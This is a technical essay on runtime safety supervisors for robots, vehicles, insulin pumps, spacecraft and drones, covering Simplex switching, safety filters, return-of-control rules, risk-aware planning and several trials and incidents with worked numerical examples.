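Simplex, the design that Mehmood and colleagues later adapted, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Factories also needed safe upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last change to the control code had shut down the whole process. Critical plants often ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output, which made upgrades harder. The other computers would outvote a single upgraded one, and if most of them ran the new program, errors caused by its bugs would become the majority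 output.

Sha and colleagues let the controllers differ, provided that each met the same safety requirements. They compare this to the oxygen mask in an airliner, which works quite differently from the pressurised cabin but also keeps the passengers alive. In its basic form, Simplex repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The main controller and the fallback controller both read the sensors, and each computes a command.
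2. A decision module predicts the state that the main controller's command would lead to by the next step.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the module sends the main controller's command to the motors.
4. Otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's command, and the fallback controller stays in charge.

The robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². With allowances for reaction time and sensor error, the decision module takes all control from the main controller when the robot is 2.5 m from the wall. Until then, the main controller has complete freedom.

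The module only has to check whether a command would keep the machine within the limits of the simpler controller. It does not have to judge whether the command is a good one, which Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out is often impossible for a complex controller. Simplex rejects a command that might take the machine outside those limits and accepts all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

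Sha and colleagues built a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upright pendulum, and invited audiences to rewrite the control software while it ran. People could add any bug they liked. According to the team, the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse.

A command can also be dangerous because it comes too late. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno gave a small indoor drone two supervisors. If a command would take the drone out of a fenced area, the first supervisor replaces it with a safe one, such as hovering. The second runs just before each deadline, in computing time reserved for it, and makes the drone hover if no command has arrived. It was needed because the software that checked the fence was itself sometimes too slow. A late command may still arrive afterwards, based on old sensor readings,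 so the designers have to decide in advance whether the drone should obey it.

### The safety filter

Simplex sends either the main controller's command or the fallback controller's. A safety filter sends the safe command closest to the one that the main controller wanted. Let u_des be the desired command, and let h, like the function that an explicit monitor stores, measure the distance from danger and equal zero at the edge of the safe set. At each moment, the filter solves

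$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The condition limits how fast h can shrink. Far from danger, h is large and can fall quickly, but at the edge of the safe set h is zero and cannot fall any further, so the machine stays inside. The constant γ determines how early the filter starts to act. Engineers call a function h that works this way a control barrier function.

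For the robot and the wall, h can simply be the distance d, and the command u is the speed towards the wall. The distance shrinks at the rate u, so the condition becomes

$$u \le \gamma d$$

With γ = 0.5 per second, the filter lets a robot commanded to drive at 2 m/s do so while it is at least 4 m away. The filter allows 1.5 m/s at 3 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m. The switching supervisor does not change the speed until 2.5 m, then brakes fully.

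| Distance from the wall | Speed with the filter | Speed with the switching supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.15 m/s | stopped |

The last column includes the 0.1 s reaction time but no sensor error. The filter's column leaves out reaction time and sensor error to keep the arithmetic short. A real filter would subtract an allowance for both from h.

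The robot takes 2.8 s to get from 4 m to 1 m with the filter and 1.7 s with the switching supervisor. The approach is slower with the filter, but the main controller never loses control. If that controller commands a turn away from the wall at 2 m, the filter allows it at once, whereas the switching supervisor is already braking and needs a rule for handing control back.

Hobbs and colleagues require that the machine always have some command that satisfies the condition, so the robot's braking capacity limits γ. A robot that follows the filter's limit has to slow down at a rate of γ times its speed. At 2 m/s and γ = 0.5, that rate is 1 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. With γ = 1, the robot could keep its full speed until 2 m, but it would then need twice the braking it has. On a wet floor that allows only 0.5 m/s², γ must not exceed 0.25. At that value, the filter starts slowing the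 robot at 8 m, compared with 4.5 m for the switching supervisor.

The filter acts early in this example because plain distance is a crude choice of h that ignores the robot's ability to brake hard near the end. Hobbs and colleagues also give an h for the wall problem based on stopping distance, with acceleration as the command. A filter that uses this h can let the robot drive fast for much longer, but it needs more mathematics and usually more computing than Simplex.

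### The smallest change and the smallest loss

A filter of this kind minimises the change to the command at each instant, which is different from minimising the harm to the task. Suppose the robot's goal is behind the wall, there is a doorway 3 m to the left, and the main controller keeps commanding 2 m/s straight ahead. At 3 m from the wall, the filter reduces the speed to 1.5 m/s, a change of 0.5 m/s. Turning the robot left at its full speed would be a change of 2.8 m/s, because it removes all the forward motion and adds as much sideways motion. The filter therefore keeps slowing the robot, which creeps towards the wall and never reaches its goal. Turning left would have brought it level with the doorway in 1.5 s.

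Hobbs and colleagues mention that engineers can also measure closeness by adding up the deviation over time. By that measure the detour deviates less, because it ends while the creeping continues. But a supervisor that works this way has to look ahead and needs some information about the goal, so it takes over part of the planner's job. A simple filter is easier to verify because it needs information only about the wall.

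Claims of minimal intervention therefore depend on what is being minimised, and over which choices. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, proves one for a monitor that watches a robot working beside a person. The monitor runs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to the same code that makes the decisions. It compares the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the contact force with fixed limits, and sorts the situation into one of four levels of risk. A policy lists the actions permitted at each level:

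| Risk | Permitted actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

The actions have severities from 0 (continue) to 3 (emergency stop). The minimal-intervention theorem states that, whatever the limits and the measurements,

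$$\text{severity}(\text{chosen action}) \le \text{severity}(a) \quad \text{for every permitted action } a$$

Readers can easily confirm this by reading down the table. Rashid acknowledges that the proofs are simple and says their value is the guarantee that the running code follows the policy.

The theorem is relative to the policy, the ranking of the actions and the list of four actions. If an engineer set the warning distance at 10 m, the robot would move very slowly whenever somebody was in the same hall, and the theorem would still hold. It would also hold if a fifth action, such as moving the arm aside, could protect the person without slowing the work. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to whoever installs the monitor. The monitor has so far run on seven invented situations, without a physical robot or live sensors.

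### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that early Simplex designs disabled the main controller after its first unrecoverable command, until someone re-enabled it by hand. This made sense for software upgrades, because a new program that had just issued a dangerous command probably contained a bug that would not go away on its own, and the old program could do the job in the meantime.

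An autonomous robot is stranded if its fallback controller can only brake, and it depends on a person if someone has to reset it. A main controller may also generate a bad command in one difficult situation but work well in all others.

Handing control back too soon causes a different problem, because the supervisor may have to intervene again almost immediately. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, the supervisor releases control as soon as the danger condition no longer applies. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and starts braking 2.5 m from the wall. After 0.1 s it has slowed to 1.9 m/s and is 2.305 m from the wall, but the stopping formula now requires only 2.295 m. The supervisor releases the brakes, the main controller speeds up, and the supervisor soon brakes again. The robot jerks towards the wall, with the brakes going on and off several times a second. This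 chatter wears out the motors and brakes, and would be very unpleasant for passengers in a car. Rashid's monitor appears open to the same problem because it judges each situation separately. A person standing right at the warning distance could make the robot alternate between slowing down and speeding up.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The rover in one of Phan and colleagues' simulations has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and must stay 0.2 m away from obstacles. At top speed it needs another 0.2 m to brake, plus 0.01 m for gaps between its sensors, so the fallback controller takes over when the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The main controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least

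$$0.41 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.81 \text{ m}$$

away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance that the rover can cover in five steps of 0.1 s, so control cannot change hands again for at least the next four steps.

A distance rule is simple, but it ignores what the main controller is about to do. Phan and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which the supervisor simulates the machine under the main controller for a set number of steps and returns control only if no new switch would occur. For the robot at the wall, the main controller would get control back immediately if it were going to turn left, but would have to wait if it were still going to drive straight ahead. This gives the main controller more freedom than a distance rule does, provided the simulation is accurate.

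Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive both switches from a single function h, which is positive only where the fallback controller can keep the system safe. The supervisor takes control if h might reach zero within the next step, with an allowance for errors in the prediction. It returns control when

$$h \ge m\,\eta \left| \frac{dh}{dt} \right|$$

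where η is the length of a step and m the number of steps for which the main controller should stay in charge. In words, the margin has to be large enough to last m steps at its present rate of change. The system's measurements must also be far enough inside their permitted ranges. This is an estimate, since the rate may change. The team could have guaranteed the m steps by assuming the fastest possible change, but the fallback controller would then have stayed in charge longer than necessary.

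The team could accept an estimate because an early return does not endanger the system. The supervisor still checks every command, so the worst result is another switch. The test system was a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, whose voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. When the team connected a controller that only raised the voltage, the supervisor took over after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps (9 ms) before the voltage would have broken the limit. Prompt return matters because the fallback controller performs worse. In normal operation, the learned controller settled the voltage in 68 to 81 ms, depending on the set-up, compared with 102 to 116 ms for the fallback controller.

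These conditions help only if the fallback controller can bring the machine to a state that satisfies them. A robot that can only brake, and has stopped 0.3 m from a wall, will never meet a condition that requires it to be 0.81 m away. The rover's fallback controller therefore stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random, turns the rover and drives until the surroundings are clear enough.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the main controller, a neural network, while the fallback controller drives. During this time, the main controller continues to propose commands, but the rover does not carry them out. The software simulates the result of each command and retrains the network, with a heavy penalty for unrecoverable commands. The supervisor stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs. The researchers then tested the network without a supervisor from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced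 the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so a rover in changing surroundings might improve less.

In 1995, Sha and colleagues used a similar trial period for new software. A new controller first ran with its output monitored but not used, and took over only after the output had settled.

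Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to mix the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes ordinary Simplex as a weighted sum in which one controller has weight 1 and the other 0, and proposes using weights in between. This is smoother, but mixing two good commands can produce a bad one. For example, if the main controller steers left around a post and the fallback controller steers right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle straight into the post.

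### When stopping does harm

Stopping can be dangerous, although engineers tend to treat it as the safest intervention. The danger is plain for an aircraft, but it can also arise on the ground. Suppose a robot arm presses a worker against a bench. The force sensor registers the contact, the supervisor stops the arm, and the brakes lock it in place, trapping the worker. Rashid's policy would produce this result because it counts excessive force as danger and responds to danger with a protective stop. The worker needs the arm to back away, but the policy does not include that action.

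Robot safety standards take this problem into account. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, requires that people be able to move a robot's joints without drive power in an emergency. ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share their space with people, generally allows twice as much force when a robot briefly knocks a person, who can recoil, as when it clamps them. Automatic release is difficult because an arm that goes limp may drop its weight on the person, and one that backs away needs a way to detect which direction is free.

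The opposite error, moving when the machine should have stayed still, injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit her as she crossed a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over so as not to block traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) forward, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

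Pulling over is a reasonable fallback manoeuvre after most crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under or right beside the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had shown the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not keep track of them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed that the company had withheld the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed that it had done so. In November Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a crash of this type.

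The new rule also has a drawback, as when Waymo cars blocked an ambulance and a fire crew during the power cut. After a collision, though, holding still is better on balance. The car has already stopped, so the decision no longer needs to be made on board for the sake of speed, and a remote person can look through the cameras before the car moves again.

The developers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order, which puts the system's purpose last, was critical to its acceptance. The system must not take over during aerial refuelling, for instance, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. It must also not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.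 When it does act, it must return control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

### Insulin pumps

Insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes show what a more graded intervention can achieve, and companies have tested several grades on patients. Too much insulin makes blood sugar fall dangerously low, while too little lets it rise, which does damage more slowly but can also become an emergency. A pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, so the most a supervisor can do is switch the pump off, well before blood sugar gets dangerously low.

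Phan and colleagues simulated a supervisor of this kind whose fallback controller stops the insulin. They deliberately gave the main controller too little training. The supervisor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and, thanks to retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. The runs used a mathematical model of a patient, which is much more regular than a person who eats, exercises and falls ill.

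The simplest commercial version stops an insulin pump when a glucose sensor reads below a set threshold. If the patient does not respond, a timer returns control after two hours and delivery resumes. In the ASPIRE In-Home trial, Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) followed 247 people for three months. Those whose pumps could stop themselves had 1.5 episodes of low blood sugar at night per week, compared with 2.2 for those with ordinary sensor-equipped pumps. Average blood sugar was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the stops did little harm to overall blood sugar control.

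A later type of pump predicts the blood sugar level half an hour ahead and stops delivering insulin before the level gets too low. Forlenza and colleagues (2018) tested one in the PROLOG trial, in which 103 people used their pumps for three weeks with this function and three weeks without it. They typically had low blood sugar 2.6% of the time with the function and 3.2% without it. Their blood sugar did not rebound afterwards.

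The systems with the most graded response adjust the insulin dose every few minutes. They reduce it when predicted blood sugar is falling, stop it when the prediction is very low, and increase it when the prediction is high. Brown and colleagues (2019) compared such a system with ordinary sensor-equipped pumps in 168 people over six months. The share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% with the ordinary pumps. The share of time with low blood sugar also fell, by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the ordinary pumps.

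The three trials had different patients and different comparisons, so their figures do not rank the designs precisely. A system that can raise the dose is doing the main controller's job as well as the supervisor's. Unlike a supervisor that only switches insulin off, it can cause an overdose. The wider range of interventions gives patients better glucose control, but engineers have to verify far more software.

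### Several supervisors at once

Interventions get harder to choose when several machines each have their own supervisor. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) simulates five small spacecraft inspecting a larger one. Each must avoid collisions, slow down as it gets closer, stay within 1 km, keep its sensor from pointing at the Sun, and remain on a path that would stay clear of the others for 500 s if its thrusters failed.

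A safety filter enforced most of these rules together, but it could not enforce the fuel limit. Every correction uses fuel, so a filter that saved fuel would have had to leave other rules unenforced. A switch handles this limit instead. Before the fuel allowance runs out, it permanently hands control to a fallback controller, which steers the spacecraft into an orbit around the larger spacecraft it was inspecting. This orbit needs no further thrust. The inspecting spacecraft cannot follow all the other rules there, but it will not hit the larger one.

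The researchers then compared a centralised filter, with one supervisor controlling all five spacecraft, and a decentralised one, with a supervisor on each spacecraft. Each decentralised supervisor had access to the other spacecraft's positions and speeds, but not the commands they were about to carry out. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of 500 s from different starting points, with the main controllers idle. Under the centralised supervisor, the spacecraft followed every rule in all the runs. Under the decentralised supervisors, they broke at least one rule in 181 runs (9.05%).

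All the failures involved one rule, which was meant to stop a spacecraft from facing the Sun if it turned its sensor towards a neighbour. Whether it would face the Sun depends on the positions of both spacecraft. Each supervisor calculated its last safe moment assuming that both would move out of the way as hard as they could, but sometimes the neighbour was following another rule and could not. When the researchers removed the rule and repeated the same 2,000 runs, the decentralised supervisors kept all the other rules in every run.

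The centralised supervisor is still self-supervision for the group, since nobody on Earth has to approve anything, but for each spacecraft it is an outside check that needs a working link. The researchers suggest letting decentralised supervisors relax the Sun rule when it conflicts with more important ones. This keeps each spacecraft independent but risks blinding a sensor, which is much less serious than a collision. The spacecraft could also share their planned actions, as long as each has a safe response for when the messages stop.

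## Weighing risk while planning, before an intervention is needed

When a supervisor blocks or replaces a command, the main controller has already chosen badly and few alternatives remain. A robot that weighs risk while it plans can detect the same danger several steps earlier and take another route to its goal. Ertle and colleagues developed a method for this as the practical part of their 2010 argument for self-supervision.

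### Safety principles

The robot maps every situation it could reach from its present one, with situations as points and actions as the connections between them. Before choosing a route, it compares each situation with a database of "safety principles", which are general rules about dangerous combinations.

The principles refer to attributes instead of particular objects. The robot's knowledge base lists the bowl as an open-topped plastic container for liquids, and the stove as extremely hot. Under one principle, a plastic object close to a hot one creates a risk of fire and toxic vapour. This principle also applies to a plastic cup beside a radiator, even if nobody considered cups or radiators when writing it. Designers give the robot a cautious core of principles before it is used. Ertle and colleagues would let the robot refine them later under controlled conditions, such as a supervised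 training phase, but they left the learning to future work.

They attach risk to situations because the same action can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Lowering the arm is fine above the worktop but dangerous above the hot plate, and the only difference is the situation it leads to.

Each principle comes with a function that calculates the risk, again as severity times probability. Designers seldom know the whole function, but they often know its extremes and can estimate the values in between. For example, they might assign a risk of 60% to a bowl touching a hot plate and 0% to a bowl a metre away, then draw a straight line between the two, which gives a risk of 45% at 25 cm. The actual risk probably falls much faster with distance, so the robot would take needless detours until somebody corrected the function.

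### How many mistakes away is the danger?

A situation can be harmless in itself even though a single wrong action there would cause harm. Ertle and colleagues therefore measure the safety margin in actions. Suppose situation B offers three actions, one of which would destroy the robot. If the robot picks an action at random, B carries a risk of 33% at a margin of one action. Situation A also offers three actions, one of which leads to B. One random action from A cannot destroy the robot, but two in a row will do so with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%.

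For a larger map, the robot does the same calculation with matrices. M holds the probability of moving from each situation to each other one, with all permitted actions equally likely. R holds the risk of each situation, with one row for each safety principle. The risk after n random actions is

$$RP_n = M^n \times R^T$$

With the situations in the order A, B, fatal and harmless, and a single principle, the example becomes

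$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 & \tfrac23 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad R^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$M R^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \tfrac13 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M^2 R^T = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac19 \\ \tfrac13 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top entries are the risks at A, which are zero after one random action and one ninth after two.

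The formula gives the risk after exactly n actions. For the robot's death, this equals the risk within n actions, because death is permanent. But the formula misses contact that ends before the last action, such as when a bowl touches the hot plate at the first step and leaves it at the second. To count such contact, the robot would have to treat it as permanent too, or add up the risks of the separate steps.

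Treating errors as random actions keeps the calculation independent of past experience, but the resulting figures depend on how the designers divide up the robot's behaviour. If they split each of the two harmless actions at B into a slow and a fast version, the fatal action becomes one of five instead of one of three, and the calculated risk falls from 33% to 20%, although the actual danger is unchanged.

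The percentages also leave out how often the robot makes errors. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong, the risk at B is about 1 in 3,000. If the plan visits A but stays away from B, the robot reaches the fatal square only after two errors in a row, which lowers the risk to 1 in 9 million. Avoiding B therefore makes the robot 3,000 times safer, although 33% is only three times 11%. But this holds only if the errors are independent. A robot that has mistaken the fatal square for its goal will make two errors in the same direction, so avoiding B makes it very little safer.

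A risk of zero is more robust than the percentages because it doesn't depend on how likely each action is. If the risk at a margin of two is zero, no pair of permitted actions leads to death. Ertle and colleagues point out that a learning robot could safely experiment in such a situation.

### An agent, some acid and a monster

To plan, the robot turns risk into a cost and searches for the cheapest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. In the simulation, each step costs 1 plus the risk, in percent, of the situation it leads to. A plan of n steps therefore costs

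$$n + \sum_{x=1}^{n} \text{risk}(S_x)$$

where S_x is the situation after step x.

The formula treats one percentage point of risk as equal to one extra step. A kitchen robot using it would accept a 5% risk of fire to save six steps. Ertle and colleagues call their version very safety-oriented. That is true in a small game, but in a house with long corridors the weight on risk would have to be much higher.

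Adding up the risks can also hide one large risk. The algorithm would choose a plan with a single 20% risk over a plan with the same number of steps and six 4% risks. Ertle and colleagues separately require every risk to stay below a tolerable threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the robot would have to remove the 20% situation from the map before comparing plans.

They tested the method in an arcade game in which an agent moves around a grid and has to reach an exit. Three squares contain acid, a monster moves back and forth, and an emerald is worth points. The only safety principle puts the risk at 100% if the agent shares a square with the acid or the monster. Adding the monster and the emerald increases the number of situations on the map from 23 to 816.

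| Version | Safety margin | Task | Steps | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid only | 1 action | Exit | 9 | 0% |
| Acid only | 2 actions | Exit | 9 | 11.1% |
| Acid and monster | 1 action | Exit | 18 | 0% |
| Acid and monster | 1 action | Emerald, then exit | 30 | 0% |
| Acid and monster | 2 actions | Emerald, then exit | 42 | 37.5% |

In the simple version, the shortest route takes five steps but runs right beside the acid, so the planner chose a nine-step detour. At a margin of two actions, the detour has a total penalty of about 37, the sum of its nine steps and three risks of 11.1%, 8.3% and 8.3%. The agent could not do better because a ledge above its starting point forces it through a narrow passage near the acid.

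With the monster present, the agent waits for it to move away before passing a rock and collecting the emerald. The last plan has 42 steps, of which 17 are the agent's moves and 25 are the monster's. The planner can predict the monster perfectly because it repeatedly moves five squares to the right and then five to the left, whereas a child in a kitchen moves less regularly.

The emerald was meant to show how a robot can weigh benefit against risk, but the cost formula has no term for the emerald's value. The planner found the lowest-cost way to collect it when told to do so, and someone else would have to decide whether it was worth a 37.5% risk. Ertle and colleagues also give no plan without the emerald at a margin of two, so readers can't tell from the table how much of that risk is due to the emerald. In the simulation, the same task looks safe at a margin of one action and dangerous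 at a margin of two, which is useful to whoever has to decide.

This study cannot show that the method would work in a real kitchen. Ertle and colleagues assumed that all the underlying processes were fault-free and that the robot's representation of its surroundings was complete, though they noted that neither assumption is trivial. The agent always has the exact position of the acid, whereas a robot that mistook the stove for a worktop would calculate zero risk there.

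### Replacing the worst case with an estimate

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes have developed a similar idea for cars, forklifts and farm machines, which they call dynamic risk management and dynamic safety management. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018) set out a framework in which a machine monitors itself and its surroundings and consults safety models while it runs.

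Schneider and colleagues use two assessments. Risk assessment estimates how dangerous the situation is and how much danger the planned behaviour would add. Capability assessment determines what the machine can do about the danger, given its condition, the weather and the equipment it is working with. The machine then adjusts its behaviour to fit both. It could keep operating with a fault that does not matter in the present situation, whereas a machine designed for the worst case would stop.

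Conditional safety certificates describe a machine's capabilities by listing the guarantees it can give and the conditions for each. Engineers write the certificates beforehand, and independent experts check them. For example, a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it may be connected to a tractor from another manufacturer. The tractor sends its guarantees to the baler, which can set the maximum speed accordingly. This takes only simple yes-or-no logic, so engineers can verify it by familiar methods.

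Risk assessment is harder to verify because it has to predict what others will do. *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* (Feth, 2020) presents a method for assessing the risk of an autonomous system's behaviour during operation. In this line of work, a safety supervisor rates collisions by their severity and how much the vehicle can still control the outcome. Early risk measures had to work on any road, so they left out the road layout, weather, lighting, traffic rules and how road users react to each other.

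A supervisor of this kind can also estimate risk from a separate source of information. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the risk of a traffic scene from front stereo camera images. They proposed it as a second channel alongside radar and lidar, which traditionally supply the measurements for such estimates. A camera and a radar are unlikely to fail in the same way, though the network is a learned component that also needs checking.

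In *SINADRA* (2020), Jan Reich and Mario Trapp added the missing knowledge about the surroundings. Their framework uses Bayesian networks, which link variables through conditional probabilities. A small invented example shows how this helps. A warehouse robot is about to pass a worker. If the worker's next item is on the far side of the aisle, the chance that the worker steps into the robot's path is 1%. If it is on the near side, the chance is 20%. The next item is on the far side 70% of the time. A robot with no information about the worker's task calculates

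$$P = 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 6.7\%$$

With a severity of 0.5, the risk without the job list is about 3.4%. If the tolerable limit is 2%, the robot has to slow down for every worker. A worst-case design would assume that the worker always steps out. With the job list, the robot calculates a risk of 0.5% or 10%, depending on the side, and has to slow down only 30% of the time. However, if the job list is out of date, the robot may pass at full speed when the true risk is 10%.

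Hitachi has tried the method for mobile robots in warehouses. Fraunhofer IESE, which worked with Hitachi, reports a predicted 20% cut in the robots' movement time where people and robots move in similar directions. This figure was not measured in a working warehouse. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) quotes Rasmus Adler, who manages the institute's work on autonomous systems, as saying the method works very well in simple environments like warehouses. The team was still adapting it to robotaxis and motorway driving.

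Other work tests whether risk estimates match what happens. *ReSonAte* (2021) calculates collision likelihood from bow-tie diagrams, which engineers use to trace how a threat can pass through a series of safeguards and cause harm. In the driving simulator CARLA, the estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. The system did not use the estimates to switch controllers or change plans, nor did it update the severity as the car drove. The developers left both for later. Haupt's *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025) stays closer to the safety principles of 2010. In it, a simulated motorway pilot infers its risk from a knowledge base of concepts and predefined safety rules.

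### NASA's flight tests

NASA has tested on-board risk assessment in flight and let it take action. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes a drone with eight motors and an ordinary commercial autopilot. Separate on-board computers monitor for hazards and can command the autopilot to change its flight mode.

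| Hazard | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too uncertain a position | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight left | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a set level | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 m) away | Hover |
| Loss of control | Depends on likelihood and severity | None, assigned landing or immediate landing |

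The last row contains the risk calculation. The computer estimates the likelihood of losing control from the health of the autopilot and motors and from the wind. Once a second, it predicts where the drone would hit the ground. It estimates the chance of a casualty from the number of people there, how many are likely to be indoors, and the energy of the impact. It sorts likelihood and severity into four levels each and looks up the action for the combination. For example, if loss of control is "probable" and the severity is "minor", the computer sends the drone to the assigned landing point.

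If several hazards occur together, an immediate landing takes priority over an assigned landing, and either takes priority over hovering. Another program then checks that the autopilot can carry out the order. For example, it would not send the drone to a landing point if the drone's navigation were not working properly.

On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the on-board computers only recorded what they would have done. On another 54, up to October 2023, they sent their commands to the autopilot. On one of these flights, the system commanded two hovers, an assigned landing and an immediate landing. On another, it responded six times, and the autopilot's own safety function responded once when the telemetry signal faded unexpectedly. The computers kept up easily, and the autopilot almost always responded as expected.

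The buildings and crowds were virtual. To raise the likelihood of losing control to at least "probable", the team entered a constant strong wind into the system rather than damaging any motors. The flights therefore tested whether the system chose the action in its tables and the drone began to carry it out, but not whether the action would have protected anyone. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual hazards prevented full validation.

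The tables can also produce a questionable choice. In the first of these flights, the drone was above a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow corridor between two virtual buildings. Immediate landing took priority over hovering, so the drone started to descend. A controlled landing is better than a crash, but this one might have ended among the people it was supposed to protect. The system predicts where the drone would fall if it failed, but does not compare the results of landing, hovering and flying on. The 2010 planner makes that comparison by assessing the situation each action leads to.

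The drone also could not resume its mission alone. After each intervention, the pilot took over, got it past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight. The drone could detect danger and choose a response by itself, but it could not find another way to its destination.

### When the safer plan loses the vote

A planner can detect a danger, produce a safer plan and still carry out the dangerous one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) gives an example from simulated driving. The system supervises an existing driving model without retraining it, and a verifier scores each proposed trajectory. In simplified form, the score is

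$$\text{score} = G \times \frac{5T + 5E + 2L}{12}$$

T is 1 if the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the car stays in its lane. G is 0 if the verifier predicts a collision, too little time to avoid a pedestrian, or a departure from the road. A trajectory needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass.

*AutoAgent0* compares its supervisor with six others, including one based on the responsibility-sensitive safety rules. Each of the six could replace the driving model's trajectory only with one that scored higher. A stationary car makes no progress, so it scores at most 7/12, or 0.58. A car that drives on can score 1 if the verifier finds nothing wrong, and it can still score 0.58 if it leaves too little time to avoid another vehicle. A braking plan that only matches that score does not replace the original trajectory.

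In one scene, animals crossed the road. The responsibility-sensitive supervisor requested braking, but the plan to drive on scored higher and was chosen, and later braking did not prevent collisions. *AutoAgent0* held the car still until the animals had crossed. In another scene, a monitor that measures the driving model's uncertainty could intervene only after three warnings in a row. It did not reach three, and the car hit a pedestrian.

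The driving model alone succeeded on 63.8% of 160 routes, compared with 55.6% with the responsibility-sensitive safety supervisor and 83.8% with *AutoAgent0*. The comparison is unfair to responsibility-sensitive safety because it scores the braking response against progress, although the method treats braking as an obligation. Part of the difference may come from this scoring rule, which the researchers imposed. The practical lesson for designers is to ignore progress when a safety rule requires a stop, and to use it only to choose among plans that the rule permits.

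If the verifier rejects every proposed trajectory, *AutoAgent0* uses a vision-language model to pick one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left, and the software generates trajectories for it. If the verifier rejects these too, the model receives the reasons and picks another manoeuvre. In one run, the car failed to pass to the right of a blocking vehicle, reversed to make room, and then succeeded on the same side.

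The researchers added the parts one at a time on a set of 200 routes:

| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking if all plans fail | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

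Braking alone prevented most collisions but left the car stuck more often. Recovery planning got the car moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone. More freedom of action therefore brought back some of the risk, although the car still collided far less often than it did without supervision.

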